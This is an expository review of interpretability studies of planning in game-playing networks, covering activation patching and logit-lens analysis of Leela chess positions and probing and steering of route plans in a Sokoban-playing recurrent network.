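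For each puzzle, Cruz changed the board slightly so that both first moves stayed legal but the network gave them a much lower probability. Cruz then patched single squares as before and recorded how the log odds of 1A and of 1B changed. Because the altered board spoils both lines, the copied activations should not favour either.

Patching the square of 1B consistently raised the odds of 1A, and patching the square of 1A raised the odds of 1B. This is hardly surprising, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one. If a and b are the network's scores for 1A and 1B, and r is the combined weight of all other moves, then

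odds of 1A = e^a / (e^b + r)

so anything that lowers b raises the odds of 1A, even if a stays the same. Suppose 1A has 50%, 1B has 40% and the other moves share 10%. Halving e^b brings 1A to 62.5% and raises its log odds from 0 to about 0.51. The policy head computes b partly from the square of 1B, so damage there would help 1A in any network built this way, whether or not the network looked ahead.

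Patching the square of the third move 3B often raised the odds of 1A, and patching the square of 3A often raised the odds of 1B. The policy head uses neither square to score the two first moves. If the network had given 1B its 40% because of rules about the present board that did not involve the square of 3B, patching that square should not have changed the score of 1B. The shift towards 1A suggests that the score of 1B depends on information about where line B goes next, which the 40% probability alone could not show. General damage from patching is an unlikely explanation, since it would tend to lower the odds of 1A.

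Cruz gives the sizes of these effects only in graphs, for four types of puzzle with 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples. The effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line, largely because the network divides its probability between two moves. In about half to two-thirds of the puzzles, the two first moves had noticeably different probabilities despite the selection, which may have weakened the effects further. The effects of the rival move's squares were strongest in the types where L12H12 responds strongly.

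The same head seems to process the two lines separately. When Cruz cut individual connections in L12H12, the ones that mattered ran from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B, with little sign of connections between the lines. This would fit a network that scores each first move using its own continuation, then converts the scores into competing probabilities in the policy head. The measurements do not show whether the lines also compete in earlier layers. Recording the raw scores a and b separately would help, because the conversion to probabilities could not cause a rise in a after damage to 3B.

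### Near-ties and rejected moves

The patching of rival lines comes closer than the other evidence so far to showing that this chess network represents an alternative line. The patching evidence is strongest on whether the alternative affects the network's choice. Damaging one line's later square shifts probability to the other line, and Cruz reports that this often leads the network to pick the other move.

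It is less clear that the network represents both lines at once, because the graphs show averages over many puzzles. If the network followed only line A in half of the puzzles and only line B in the other half, the averages would still show an effect for both third moves. Results for individual puzzles could rule this out. The separate connections in L12H12 make it plausible that the network represents both lines at once, but those results are also averages.

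The experiment does not show that the network evaluates either line by its predicted result. Patching replaces everything the network has stored on a square, so it cannot distinguish information that a rook may land there from an estimate of how good that move would be. Jenner's unpublished test of positions with two winning lines, which he described to Filan, is more relevant because it measured the network's estimate of winning.

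After choosing a move, this network cannot carry the rival move over to the next turn, because every forward pass starts again from the board. Little computation remains within the forward pass after the choice, because the policy head makes that choice at the very end.

The main limitation is that Cruz used only positions where both first moves had a probability of at least 30%, so the results concern near-ties. They do not show that the network works out continuations for inferior moves that it confidently rejects. Much of ordinary search consists of working out such continuations, because a program often has to follow a tempting move for several turns to discover why it fails.

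Cruz also examined a few positions in which two different first moves each force mate in two, building them by hand because the Lichess database contained none of the required type. In one of them the network preferred another move to both mates, yet L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of the two mating lines, though weakly. When Cruz changed the board to make the competing rook moves less attractive, the network preferred the mates and the head attended to those squares much more strongly. This suggests that some trace of a line can remain when the network rejects it, but one constructed position is weak evidence. In these positions, unlike in the 609 puzzles, the head connected squares in one line with squares in the other.

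### Later evidence on second-choice moves

Lin and colleagues have since compared the two highest-rated moves in BT4, including in positions where the first led the second by at least 80 percentage points. The second move's probability in these positions is at most 10%, so the network has clearly rejected it. For each move, the researchers ranked features by how much removing them changed the move's probability and kept the top 100. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number of distinct features across the two lists. The overlap averaged 7.05% across all positions and 1.63% in the clear-cut ones, which corresponds to about 3 shared features out of 100.

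In the clear-cut positions, removing a feature from one move's list changed later features on the same list by 67.1% on average, but features on the other move's list by only 1.8%. The network seems to process the two moves in parallel, much as L12H12 seemed to keep the two lines apart. But the same result could occur even if none of the features concerned a later move. The network has to score every legal move, so some features will always affect the second choice, whether they represent its continuation or only the pieces it attacks. The low overlap may also be partly noise, since Lin and colleagues note that measurements are less reliable for moves with low probabilities.

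Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as part of its input. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn and measured the change in a move's raw score rather than its probability, which also depends on the scores of other moves. In positions where a move could fork the king and queen, raising the rating input from 700 to 2500 reduced the probability of the best alternative from 13–15% to 6–9%, depending on the forking piece. But the heads that influenced that alternative's score lay deeper in the network, by an average of 0.22 to 0.29 of a layer. The same happened with blunders that left a piece free to capture. A move's probability can therefore fall without later layers contributing less to its score. Litman did not test whether those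 layers represent what would happen after the move.

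## When the chess network finds the winning move and plays another

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the Leela network seems to look ahead to a win and still choose a different move. Its activations favour the winning move partway through the forward pass, but its final output favours another, often by a wide margin. In the near-ties that Cruz studied, by contrast, the network gave both lines a good chance of being played.

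### Reading a move preference from a middle layer

Leela's policy head turns the last layer's activations into move probabilities. The logit lens, which the writer nostalgebraist introduced for language models in a 2020 post, applies the output stage to an earlier layer's activations instead. This is simple in most current transformers because each layer only adds to the residual stream. A researcher takes the stream after layer k, rescales it once and passes it to the output stage, as if the later layers had added nothing.

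Leela is less convenient because it rescales the residual stream itself, twice in every layer:

u = norm(a · h(l−1) + attention(h(l−1)))

h(l) = norm(a · u + MLP(u))

Here h(l) is the stream after layer l, u is the stream halfway through the layer, norm is the rescaling and a is a constant of about 2.34. The policy head normally receives numbers that have gone through all of these steps. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the attention and MLP terms to zero in every layer after k but kept the rescaling. They also removed the constants that the later rescaling steps add. Keeping these constants made little difference, changing the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

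This gives a probability for every legal move at every layer. To check that these readings were meaningful, the researchers used them to choose moves in chess games between the layers, which are numbered 0 to 14. The reading after layer 0 earned a rating of 609, layer 5 reached 993, layer 11 reached 1117 and layer 13 reached 1670. The full network reached 2268. So the readings are meaningful enough to produce increasingly good chess, but the last layer alone adds about 600 points. Much of the network's strength comes from computation after the point where it stops favoring the winning move in these puzzles.

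### A mate in two

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is the network's top choice at some earlier layer but not at the output. They filtered puzzles for difficulty much as Jenner and colleagues had, and also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves of the solution had been played. This shows that the network can find the later moves when it reaches those positions, but not that it looked ahead to them when choosing the first move.

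In their main example, Black captures on f1 with the queen, giving check. The white king takes the queen, and a black rook mates on d1. The lens gives these probabilities for four of Black's moves:

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes on h2 | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
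| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The network plays the retreat to c8, which loses. So does every other move except the queen sacrifice.

The winning capture already has the highest probability after layer 0, which can hardly be the result of look-ahead. At that layer, the queen's four possible captures share 98% of the probability, so a rule that favours capturing with the queen would explain that ranking. The change at layer 12 is more specific, with the winning capture rising to 88% and the losing capture on h2 almost disappearing. This layer contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first's. Two layers later, the winning capture has fallen to 5.8%.

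### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

The network might get these puzzles wrong simply because its look-ahead fails. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles. The network gives the right move some probability even when it plays another, so they could measure whether an intervention lowered that probability.

They patched the third move's target square and, for comparison, random squares. They counted look-ahead as present if the patch on the target square lowered the log odds of the right move further than 95% of the random patches did. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test, 85.9% met this standard. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting head L12H12's single connection from the third move's square to the first's did more damage than cutting its other 4,095 connections together. In the mate-in-two, cutting that single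 connection reduced the output probability of the queen sacrifice from 5.8% to 1.0%.

Probes could also predict the third move from the activations, with up to 79% accuracy on the forgotten puzzles compared with 90% on solved ones. Part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a randomly initialised network also did worse on the forgotten ones. Because the network was going to play a different first move, Sandmann and colleagues had to give the probe the target square of the right one, and the probe predicted the continuation from there.

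None of these three tests uses the logit lens. Even if the lens's readings from the middle layers are unreliable, the network evidently contains information about the winning line, and that information still affects the output.

### Whether the middle layers really prefer the winning move

The further claim that the network first chose the winning move and then switched to another is based on evidence from the lens, and there are reasons to be careful with that evidence.

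A puzzle counts as forgotten if the network plays the wrong move after ranking the right one first at any of more than a dozen earlier layers. Early layers tend to rank captures and checks highly, and the right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles. Some of these moves must have ranked first at an early layer for reasons unrelated to the line that follows.

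The lens may also give distorted readings, because an early layer could store information in a form that later layers convert before the policy head uses it. Some evidence supports assuming a common format across layers. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, used a similar technique on the Go network Leela Zero and found channels whose meaning persisted throughout the network. A different method, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer to bring its reading as close as possible to the final output. Sandmann and colleagues rejected it because it would penalise the differences from the final output that they wanted to study. That seems right, but it leaves any distortion in the plain lens uncorrected.

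A better check is to interfere with look-ahead and see whether the reading at layer 13, the last before the output, changes. The researchers did this on 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and layer 13 ranked the right move first. Cutting the L12H12 connection cost the right move its first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for cutting all the head's other connections and 5.8% for cutting only the strongest of those. L13H3, a head in layer 13, partly makes up for the loss. Cutting the corresponding connection in both heads displaced the right move in 44.4% of the puzzles, against 7.5% for a comparable cut elsewhere.

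This is good evidence that the reading at layer 13 often depends on where the line goes next. If the reading were purely an artefact of the method, it could not respond in this way. But the test covers only 3,781 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, those in which the right move ranked first at layer 13. Cutting both connections displaced the move in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% for the control cut. The 32.2% amounts to about 1,200 puzzles, or one in seven of all the forgotten ones. Sandmann and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds because the information can also travel by other paths. However, the right move's median probability at this layer was only 39%, so a modest disturbance could be enough to displace it.

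The researchers also gave Leela's search the move preferences from layer 13 instead of the output's. With a budget of eight positions to evaluate, the engine then solved 75.3% of forgotten puzzles, up from 53.7%. Forgotten puzzles are by definition ones that the final layer gets wrong, so any competent alternative would help, and the gain doesn't show that layer 13 is better overall. Layer 13 did worse on solved puzzles, which the final layer gets right by definition.

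The network also avoids bad moves through late changes of preference. In another of the paper's examples, a check that simply loses the queen leads at layers 9 and 10 with a probability of nearly 50%. At the output, the check has 0.3% and a winning knight sacrifice has 87.6%. Through the lens, the rejection of this blunder looks much like the rejection of the mate. The network may have calculated that the check loses, or a better rule may have overridden an early preference for queen checks. A move's lead at a middle layer shows that the network gave it a high score, but not whether the network considered it in any stronger sense.

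### A learned preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgotten puzzles to a general preference for safe moves, which the late layers apply even when a sacrifice wins. In 87.3% of the puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The 87.3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter for difficult puzzles already favours sacrifices.

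More informative is how the readings change from layer to layer in ordinary positions. The researchers borrowed measures of chess concepts, such as king safety and threats, from Stockfish 8, an older engine whose evaluation rules people wrote by hand. For each legal move they calculated how much it would change a concept, then averaged over the moves using a layer's probabilities:

preference of layer l for concept c = Σ P(move at layer l) × (c after the move − c before it)

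If a layer gives 60% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that reduces it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 points. Across 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

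To test whether this preference causes the network to drop the winning move, the researchers steered against it. For each concept, they calculated the direction in the activations that most increases the full network's preference for it, averaged over ordinary positions. They added that direction, or its reverse, to the activations at all 64 squares. The best setting reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats, using a vector added at layer 13 that was half as long as a typical square's activation vector. On a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, steering of this kind raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, measured on puzzles not used to choose the strength. Random directions did substantially worse. With the best setting, the network also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the 53 that were also in the general collection.

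So steering that uses no information about the particular position recovers most of the missed wins, but this does not show that the middle layers had already found each of them. In the general collection, the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, so a more aggressive network will find more of them whether or not it had computed the winning line. The success rate was higher, at 62.4%, on forgotten puzzles in that collection, which would make sense if the winning move already had some support in those puzzles.

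The "safety" direction might merely encode a bias against captures and checks. Sandmann and colleagues found that concepts that better separate these moves from others also steer the network somewhat better. But three of the four safety concepts steered it considerably better than this relation predicts. The effect therefore seems to involve more than the type of move, although the concepts come from Stockfish and may only roughly match the network's own.

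The most direct evidence for an override comes from steering much earlier in the network, at layer 2. Steering towards exposing the enemy king there recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general collection. The right move's probability stayed close to normal in the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. If the steering had worked by helping the network find the solution, the probability should have risen in the middle layers. Something in the final layer usually makes the sacrifice less likely, and the early steering weakened that effect. How the network implements this is unknown.

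### What training would have asked for

However, the network might be doing what it was trained to do. Its policy head learned to imitate a search, and if that search neglected these sacrifices, an accurate imitation would neglect them too.

Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, with the settings used to generate the network's training data. The right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have been the sacrifice, but they most likely never did. The network had to generalise from other positions, in which giving up a queen is usually a mistake, so it learned a preference against such sacrifices that misleads it in these puzzles.

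The search succeeds because it plays the sacrifice on its own board, runs the network again on the new position and finds that the player is winning, which a single forward pass cannot do. With the training settings, it tries every legal first move at least once, so it tries the sacrifice even if the network initially gave it a low probability. If the search then abandons a move, it does so because of the positions that the move leads to.

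### Losing to a preference or losing a comparison

In the forgotten puzzles, the network represents the rejected line in some detail. The line's later move can be read from the activations, interfering with that move's square changes the output, and the trace lasts until the end of the forward pass. The rejection is also clearer than in Cruz's near-ties, since the right move's median final probability is only 15.9%.

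The value head, which estimates the chances of winning, does not establish whether the network rejected the line because of where it leads. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the right move above the position after the move the network plays. But these ratings come from separate forward passes, after the moves have been made on the board. In the puzzle position itself, the value head does not detect the win. In the mate-in-two, it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning, which rises to 99.8% only after the queen has captured on f1.

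The averages are similar, if less extreme. The value head gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues compared the first figure with what one would expect from the moves the network is inclined to play:

expected chance of winning = Σ P(move) × (chance of winning after the move)

This came to 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. More than half of it comes from the right move, which has an average probability of 16.9%. So the value head shows no sign of a win beyond what the network's own move probabilities would produce.

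If the network had correctly compared the results of the two lines, it would have played the sacrifice. A general preference for safe-looking moves explains the error more easily. The moves that replace the sacrifice look safe but are often terrible. On average, 27.0% of the probability in forgotten puzzles goes to moves that leave the player more than two pawns' worth behind. Steering the network along a single direction calculated from ordinary games changes its decision in thousands of unrelated puzzles, which also suggests a general preference.

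The network may still compare moves in a cruder way, by estimating how the sacrifice turns out and then discounting that estimate heavily because lines that begin by giving up a queen so often contain a mistake. Such a discount would look like a preference for safety and would respond to the same steering. Applying the logit lens to the value head could help separate the two explanations. If the estimated chance of winning rose at layer 12 along with the sacrifice's probability and then fell, the late layers would be overriding a favourable estimate. If it never rose, the network probably represented the moves but not the fact that they win.

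There is also no evidence that the network works out a line following the quiet move and prefers it to the sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues looked for later moves only in the solution, not after the quiet move the network plays. In the mate-in-two, the retreat to c8 has a probability below 0.1% at layer 12 and becomes the top choice only at the output. This leaves few layers in which the network could have looked several moves past the retreat once it was a serious candidate, though the lens could miss computation on a move that still had a low score.

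## A plan that can be read and changed in a Sokoban network

Researchers have gone further with a network that plays Sokoban than with the chess network. They have read the Sokoban network's planned route from its activations, written in a different route, and found that the network often followed the new one. The network can also work on the same plan over many steps of the game.

### The puzzle

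In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and at most 8 × 8 squares to move in. When the player steps onto a box's square, the box moves one square in the same direction, as long as the next square is free. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the player encounters the problem.

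Bush and colleagues built levels with a trap. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target looks like progress, but it blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the far box. To solve the level, the player has to push the near box out of the way first.

The wrong push in this trap brings an immediate reward, because the networks gain 1 point for each box they push onto a target. They lose 1 point for pushing a box off a target and gain 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for every step.

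### A network trained only by reward

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan from reward alone. Earlier systems had either searched using a model of the game or used networks whose structure imitated search. The 2019 network had neither a model of the game nor such a structure. Training made the network more likely to take steps that led to more reward, and never required it to predict how the board would change.

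They called the design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each layer holds a separate list of numbers for every square of the board. To update a square, the layer combines the numbers on that square with those on the eight squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. A memory mechanism controls how much of the old numbers survives each update. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs all three of them three times for every step of the game:

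s(t) = f(f(f(s(t−1), i(t)), i(t)), i(t))

Here s(t) stands for the network's activations after game step t, i(t) for the board as the network receives it, and f for one run through the three layers, called an internal step. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network also feeds a summary of the whole board back to every square to spread information faster. After the third internal step, a small output network turns the activations into a probability for each possible move.

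Guez and colleagues generated levels automatically and sorted them into three sets. Unfiltered levels came straight from the generator, medium levels were those a simple version of the network had failed ten times, and hard levels were those a trained DRC(3,3) had failed ten times. After a billion steps of training on unfiltered levels, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of those it had not seen. A large ResNet, a standard convolutional network without memory, solved 96%, and a network built around a learned model of the game solved 84%. DRC(3,3) lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes instead of four.

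Bush and colleagues trained one DRC(3,3), and Taufeeque and colleagues trained another. Taufeeque's network has 1.29 million parameters, just over 1% as many as the chess network.

### Extra time before the first step

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should handle new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute. To test the last of these, they made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept updating its activations. The share of medium levels it solved rose by about 5%. A similar network whose memory was not arranged as a grid showed no such gain.

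Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results in their copy of the network. Six of these thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, though performance fell slightly beyond 16 steps. With the extra steps, the network newly solved 6.9% of levels and newly failed 2.2%. Thinking time helped most on levels with long solutions. In the newly solved levels, the network had previously pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

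The network shows the same short-sightedness in the corridor levels, where conditions are more controlled. Bush and colleagues varied the length of the corridor and counted how many thinking steps the network needed to solve at least half of the levels. It needed none for a corridor of two squares, two steps for ten squares and three steps for fourteen. One would expect this if the network has to connect the far end of the corridor with the entrance before it can avoid the trap.

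These results still do not show what the network does with the extra time. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that other networks that choose actions can also do significantly better with more computation and the same number of parameters. In the corridor, the extra time might just let information travel further across the board, where learned rules could use it. Researchers had to look at the network's activations to find out whether it was working on a route.

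### Reading a route one square at a time

The network has separate activations for every square, so Bush and colleagues guessed that it would store its plan as a kind of map. Besides the probe for the direction in which a box would next leave a square, they trained one for the side from which the player would next step onto the square. Both probes also had a "never" class for squares where the move would not happen.

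The smallest probe sees only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square, and it has 160 weights. Since the right answer for most squares is "never", a probe could score a high accuracy by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which for each answer is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "up", for example, precision is the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the real "up" squares that it finds. The score for box directions, averaged over the four directions and "never", was about 0.93 in the second layer. The same kind of probe scored about 0.25 on the raw board.

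That is a weak baseline, because one square of the raw board shows little more than whether it holds a wall, a box or a target. A fairer comparison uses probes that see a block of nine squares. These scored about 0.52 on the raw board and about 0.95 on the network's activations. Seeing the neighbours doubled the baseline's score but hardly improved the score on the activations, so the network evidently stores the information about each square at that square. A probe that has 160 weights and sees only one square could not work out a route across the board by itself.

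The team also tested whether the network stores when it will make each move, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes for this did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even when they received a whole layer's activations. The plan seems to consist of directions attached to squares rather than a numbered list of moves. These directions do not fully specify the sequence of actions, because they do not show which box the player will push first. Taufeeque and colleagues partly recovered this information with other probes, which reached an F1 score of 74.2% for the next box and 54.3% for the next target.

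Their probe for box directions also worked on hard levels, with an F1 score of 86.4%. It read the activations of all three layers at a square, and they left out the first five steps of each game, while the plan was still forming. The probe correctly predicted over 90% of the pushes that the network later made, up to 50 steps in advance. Half of the unfiltered training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer. The 90% figure does not count predictions of pushes that the network never made, but the F1 score counts them as errors.

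The decoded plan also improves while the player stands still. Bush and colleagues gave the network five thinking steps (15 internal steps) at the start of 1,000 games and applied the probes after each internal step. The arrows matched the network's later behavior increasingly well. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded routes also grew longer. The network thus uses thinking time to extend and correct its routes, a process that *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later examined in detail.

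Bush and colleagues saved 50 versions of the network from the first 50 million steps of training, and the versions with more readable plans also gained more from thinking time. This is weaker evidence, since a network improves at many things at once early in training.

### Making the network take the longer route

To test whether the network uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In the player-route levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the player can reach them by either route. In the box-route levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the player can push the fourth to its target by either route. The team drew 25 levels of each kind, then rotated and reflected them to get eight versions of each, for a total of 200 per kind. Without intervention, the network takes the short route.

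The researchers steered the network by taking a probe's weights for the answer they wanted and adding them to the activations on a square. They added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step of the game. They also added the weights for the direction of the long route to its first square, until the player or the box had gone that way. An attempt counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. The table also gives success rates for control edits with random probes.

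| Layer edited | Player route, trained probes | Player route, random probes | Box route, trained probes | Box route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box-route result in layer 3 is more convincing than the player-route result, although its success rate is lower. In the player-route tests, the five random probes had an average success rate of 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have succeeded in more than half of the levels. Disturbing the squares of the short path seems to be something that can make the network avoid it, even if the disturbance does not mean "never". The random probes rarely made the network push a box the long way round in layer 3, so general disturbance does not explain the box-route result.

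The 200 levels of each kind also contain only 25 different layouts, all simple. The tests don't show that the network had considered the long route before the edit.

Another experiment gives better evidence that a later step influences the present one. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the network could solve without thinking time. In one version of the test, they edited only the square at the corridor's entrance, marking it as one the player would step onto on the way in. The edit added no information about the box the player was about to push. It was highly successful in layer 2, where it led the network to push the near box aside and solve levels it would otherwise have failed, much as if it had been given thinking time.

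### Editing plans on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues considered the handmade levels too easy and ran their tests on standard hard ones. They also changed the form of the edit:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · p) × p / |p|²

Here h is the list of activations on a square, p is the probe's weights for the new direction, and h · p is the probe's score for that direction. The formula adds just enough of p to raise the score to a chosen level α, and adds nothing if the score is already that high. The team also set the scores for the other answers to zero. They needed this more precise edit to see an effect on hard levels.

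They then checked whether the box moved in the new direction, which it did in 49.3% of 24,000 tests. The network seemed to resist pushes that would obviously ruin the level, such as putting a box against a wall when its target lay away from the wall. The researchers therefore also calculated a best case, in which they tried all three other directions for each situation and counted a success if the box moved in at least one of them without getting stuck in this way. The success rate was then 82.5%.

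Some of this difference comes simply from having three attempts. If each attempt worked 49.3% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the three would work in

1 − (1 − 0.493)³ ≈ 87%

of situations. The higher figure therefore does not confirm that the network was avoiding deadlocks. Taufeeque and colleagues mention another possible reason for the failures, which is that they changed only one square. The surrounding squares still held the old route, and the contradiction may have made the network malfunction. Either way, 49.3% is the better guide to how reliably a researcher can redirect a particular box.

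Their results for the player's own path differed greatly from those on the handmade levels. Editing the player's direction worked in only 7.1% of tests on hard levels, or 20.7% in the best case. Bush and colleagues had blocked a whole path, step after step, in levels where either path led to the same boxes. On the hard levels, by contrast, the player usually has to be in a particular place to make the next push, so the plan for the boxes largely determines where it walks. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network prioritizes box directions and uses the player's directions as secondary guidance. In a simple level with one box and two equally good paths, the player's directions were enough to determine which one it took.

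When the researchers stopped making the edits that imposed a plan, the network usually found a better route and followed it. In one nearly empty level, it followed the imposed route for four steps, then switched to a shorter one. The network evidently keeps revising its plan as it plays.

Together, the tests support the claim that the network represents a plan that influences its actions, at least for the boxes, though editing a single square fails about half the time.

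Steering the network also seems harder to reproduce than reading its plan. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether the network planned, without telling them what Bush and colleagues had found. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the earlier study's 11 findings and did better on probing than on steering. This support is only partly independent, because Chung worked on both studies and the agents' language models may have seen the original paper in training.

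### Walking in circles to gain time

The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Each step carries a small penalty and the circle brings the puzzle no closer to a solution, so one would expect training to have removed this behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues call it pacing and argue that it gives the network time to improve its plan before making a push it cannot undo. They recorded 13,702 of these circles on medium levels and tested the idea in several ways.

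Most circles begin within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still poor and a mistake does the most harm. The team also compared steps inside circles with steps at the same point in other games. On hard levels, the F1 score of the decoded plan was 51.1% at the start of a circle and 68.1% in the other games. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 in the other games. The plans also grew faster during circles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37. The lower starting point may explain part of this, since a poor plan has more room to improve.

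Replacing the circles with waiting is a stronger test. If the network circles because it needs time to think, it should circle less after it has had that time. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the circles in the first five steps of play. In another test, the researchers made the network stand still when it was about to walk a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed, for at least 30 steps, the same path it would have taken after the circle, which suggests that the walking itself contributed little.

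The original network had no action for standing still. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions that did, with a penalty for waiting that ranged from half the penalty for walking to the same penalty. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the network waited instead of walking, while the total number of steps spent waiting and circling stayed roughly constant. The share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%, so the versions did not play equally well, but the explanation does predict that waiting would replace walking.

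On this evidence, the researchers describe most of the pacing as deliberate and a smaller part as accidental. "Deliberate" means that training favoured pacing because it gave the network extra computation. This doesn't require the network to represent a need for more time. A probe for whether the network was currently pacing reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". A simpler mechanism could be enough to produce the pacing. If training made pushes unlikely while the route for a box was still unclear, the player would have little to do except walk around.

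### Larger boards, other networks and another game

The output network of DRC(3,3) accepts only one size of board. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next step from every square, then combined the probes' outputs. The rest of the network could then play on boards of any size without further training. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were more than 10 squares long in both directions, some of them three to four times as large as the training levels. But in a series of zigzag levels, it failed on those of 16 × 16 squares or larger, however much computing time it had. It also makes simple mistakes, such as repeatedly trying to put two boxes on the same target in one standard level, removing each to make room for the other.

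Other versions of the DRC gave similar results, with differences that roughly follow their computing power. DRC(1,1), which runs a single layer once per game step, has a readable plan but predicts distant pushes less well. Thinking time removed about 60% of its early circles. Bush and colleagues also steered a version with one layer repeated nine times and another with nine layers that run once. The nine-layer version, which is closer to an ordinary recurrent network, also improved its plan during thinking time, so the repeated internal steps are not essential. According to *Looped Actor* (2026), Anokhin and colleagues found that carrying activations from one game step to the next reduces the depth a Sokoban network needs within each step.

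A ResNet keeps nothing between game steps, yet it also seems to form long plans. In a ResNet with nine blocks of layers, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The plan takes shape over the early and middle layers, and the network has to compute it again after every step, so it cannot use extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues steered a larger ResNet, and their edits worked very well in the first layer, even though later layers held a more readable plan. They suggest that the network forms a first draft of the plan in the first layer. But such an early edit could also affect how the network processes the board in general, so this evidence is less clear than the DRC results.

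Outside Sokoban, there are only early results. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the player collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. With their original probes, they found little sign of a plan for the whole game. After some experimenting, they found that probes could predict which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps. They suspect that the network plans towards nearby goals, such as a pill that lets it eat the ghosts, and that the 16-step limit only roughly matches these plans. They reported no steering tests. Both games take place on a grid that matches the layout of the network's activations, which makes a route easier for the network to store and for researchers to find. It is not yet known whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment without this structure.

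## How the Sokoban network builds routes and settles on one

Probes can read the Sokoban network's planned route, but they do not show how the network arrives at it. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined the weights of the network from the group's 2024 study. They worked out much of the procedure by which it assembles a route, abandons pieces that lead nowhere and settles on one of two routes for the same box. (The paper also appeared under the title *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.)

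### A map for each direction

Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Any one of these numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a map of the board called a channel, so the network has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them all and could say what most of them do. Twenty channels concern boxes, and each is strongly active on the squares from which the network will later push a box in a particular direction. If a "down" channel is active on three squares of a column and a "right" channel on the two squares that follow, the network plans to push the box down three times and then right twice.

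Ten more channels do the same for the player's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, 21 have no known purpose, and the rest mark targets and other objects or hold the player's next move.

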